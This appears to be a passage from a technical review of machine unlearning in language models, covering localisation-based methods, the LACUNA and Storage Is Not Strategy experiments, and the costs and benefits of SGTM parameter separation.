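*Routing-Aware Expert Calibration for Machine Unlearning in Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* reports that forget data activate several experts in DeepSeek and Qwen models, so updating only one cannot remove all the relevant knowledge. It proposes TRACE, which selects the experts that matter most for the forget data. TRACE also weights retained examples according to their routing, because one global weight on the retain loss cannot correct the imbalance between forget and retain data in every expert.

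To find out whether a mixture-of-experts design reduces damage, researchers would need to train a dense model and a mixture-of-experts model on the same data, then compare the damage once both have forgotten the same amount.

### Whether knowing the location helps

Some methods try to find the parameters that hold the unwanted knowledge and update only those. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, questioned the assumption behind this approach. According to *SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning in language models, their controlled experiments showed that updating randomly chosen regions worked just as well.

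The first-order formula predicts this if the forget and retain gradients have the same relative lengths and the same cosine in every region. Choosing a region helps only if its forget and retain gradients overlap less than those elsewhere or if the retain loss curves less there.

The method of localisation can also matter. In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2025) compared methods that trace which components affect the output with one that identifies where the model looks up a fact. They hypothesise that the lookup stage is the better place to intervene. An update that blocks only a later stage may leave the fact in the activations, where an attacker could extract it another way.

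In these experiments, the location of the knowledge had to be inferred, but Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, built models in which they knew it from the start. They further trained OLMo models with 1 and 7 billion parameters on invented personal records, such as e-mail addresses and phone numbers. They divided the records into six groups and let each group update only its own randomly scattered 5 percent of the eligible weights. Three groups formed the forget set and the other three the retain set, while ordinary text updated all the weights.

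Boglioni and colleagues scored localisation as the probability that an unlearning method changes a random weight from the forget region more than a random weight from outside it, so chance is 0.5. When the smaller model had to forget e-mail addresses, SimNPO scored highest of the ordinary methods, at only 0.515. It still forgot almost as well as an "oracle" that was given the true location and applied gradient ascent, combined with training on the retain data, to those weights. The oracle scored 0.915, preserved the retained records well and harmed general ability less than SimNPO did.

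The oracle also made the knowledge harder to recover. Boglioni and colleagues fine-tuned the unlearned models on other personal records and then prompted them for the forgotten ones. The oracle leaked the fewest e-mail addresses, though SimNPO resisted the attack equally well for the numerical records.

The oracle result is promising, but the location of the updated weights may not be the only reason for it, because SimNPO uses a different objective and updates many more weights. The decisive control would be to apply the oracle's objective to a random set of weights of the same size. The forget set also contained different kinds of records from the retain set, because some methods forgot poorly when both contained the same kind. The experiment therefore avoids some of the hardest cases, where the retained facts closely resemble the forgotten ones.

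Storing forget and retain records in separate weights did not make ordinary unlearning methods precise. The masks in LACUNA select scattered individual weights, so both sets of records still use the same hidden units, and their gradients can overlap. SGTM reserves whole attention heads and hidden units, and turns them off while training on some of the retained text, which may be why it separates the representations as well as the weights.

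Qian, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Storage Is Not Strategy*, tested more directly whether knowing where a fact is stored helps to change it. They taught a model 36 invented facts through known sets of parameters. A localisation score identified those parameters almost perfectly (0.981 on the same scale, where 0.5 is chance). Updating the parameters where training had put the fact was the better choice for only 17 of the 36 facts, while updating a low-rank adapter was better for 35. The best place to change a fact therefore often differed from the place that stored it.

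Their alternative scores each group of parameters by the predicted effect of the actual unlearning update:

$$\frac{e_F - \max(e_R, e_P, 0)}{|e_N| + \epsilon}$$

Each $e$ comes from the dot product between the update and the gradient of a test loss, counting only that group's parameters. $e_F$, $e_R$ and $e_P$ predict forgetting, damage to retained data and damage to other protected behaviour, and $e_N$ measures the effect on neutral text. The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. The score favours groups in which the update causes forgetting with little first-order damage.

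On TOFU, the reported overlap implies that only a quarter of the parameter groups the score selected for NPO were also selected for SimNPO, and vice versa. The best location for unlearning therefore depends on the method as well as the model.

Qian and colleagues combined this selection with an option to replace some of the parameters late in the run. On the LACUNA models, the combination scored higher on forgetting minus damage than the chosen baselines in all six comparisons that used NPO or SimNPO. With gradient ascent and retain training, several baselines with a fixed selection did better. The results suggest that gradient overlap within a group can help decide where to unlearn, but the selection score also includes predicted forgetting and the effect on neutral text, so the comparisons do not isolate the effect of lower overlap.

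### What separation costs

SGTM and gradient routing require the developer to choose the forget domain before training and to label at least part of it. That may be feasible for hazardous biology, which a developer can anticipate, but it is much harder for privacy requests.

SGTM also worsened general performance. The Wikipedia model's loss on general topics was as high as that of an ordinary model trained with about 5 percent less computation, though Shilov and colleagues give the figure as 6 percent in their introduction. Both models trained on filtered data had a lower loss on general topics than the ordinary model, because the computation saved by leaving out biology was used to train them on other text.

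In return, SGTM removed more biology knowledge than either filter at the same general loss. On medicine, chemistry and environment articles, its final loss was between those of the two filtered models. It preserved some of the knowledge that the stricter filter removed, but learned less biology from those articles than the model with the weaker filter.

The biology knowledge SGTM removed was also hard to restore. The model needed 92 million tokens of biology text to return to the ordinary model's level, as did the strictly filtered model. The SGTM model may have resisted partly because it was weaker overall. Shilov and colleagues compared it with a less thoroughly trained model that had the same general loss and had seen no articles labelled as biology. The two recovered at the same rate in the later stages of fine-tuning.

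How much SGTM would reduce general performance in larger models is uncertain. The bilingual experiments used models with 8 to 64 million parameters, and the Wikipedia model had 254 million. Boglioni and colleagues masked individual weights in a model with 7 billion parameters and changed its scores on most general benchmarks only slightly, so the masking itself is practical at that size. But their masks did not reserve whole units or turn them off during training, so their results do not show how much SGTM would reduce performance at that size.

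A developer who has trained a model with SGTM can remove the chosen domain by setting the reserved parameters to zero, without running an unlearning method. A single training run therefore produces a version with the knowledge for trusted users and a version without it. Easier unlearning would still be useful if zeroing the parameters left some of the domain's knowledge in the model, or if a later request covered only part of the domain.
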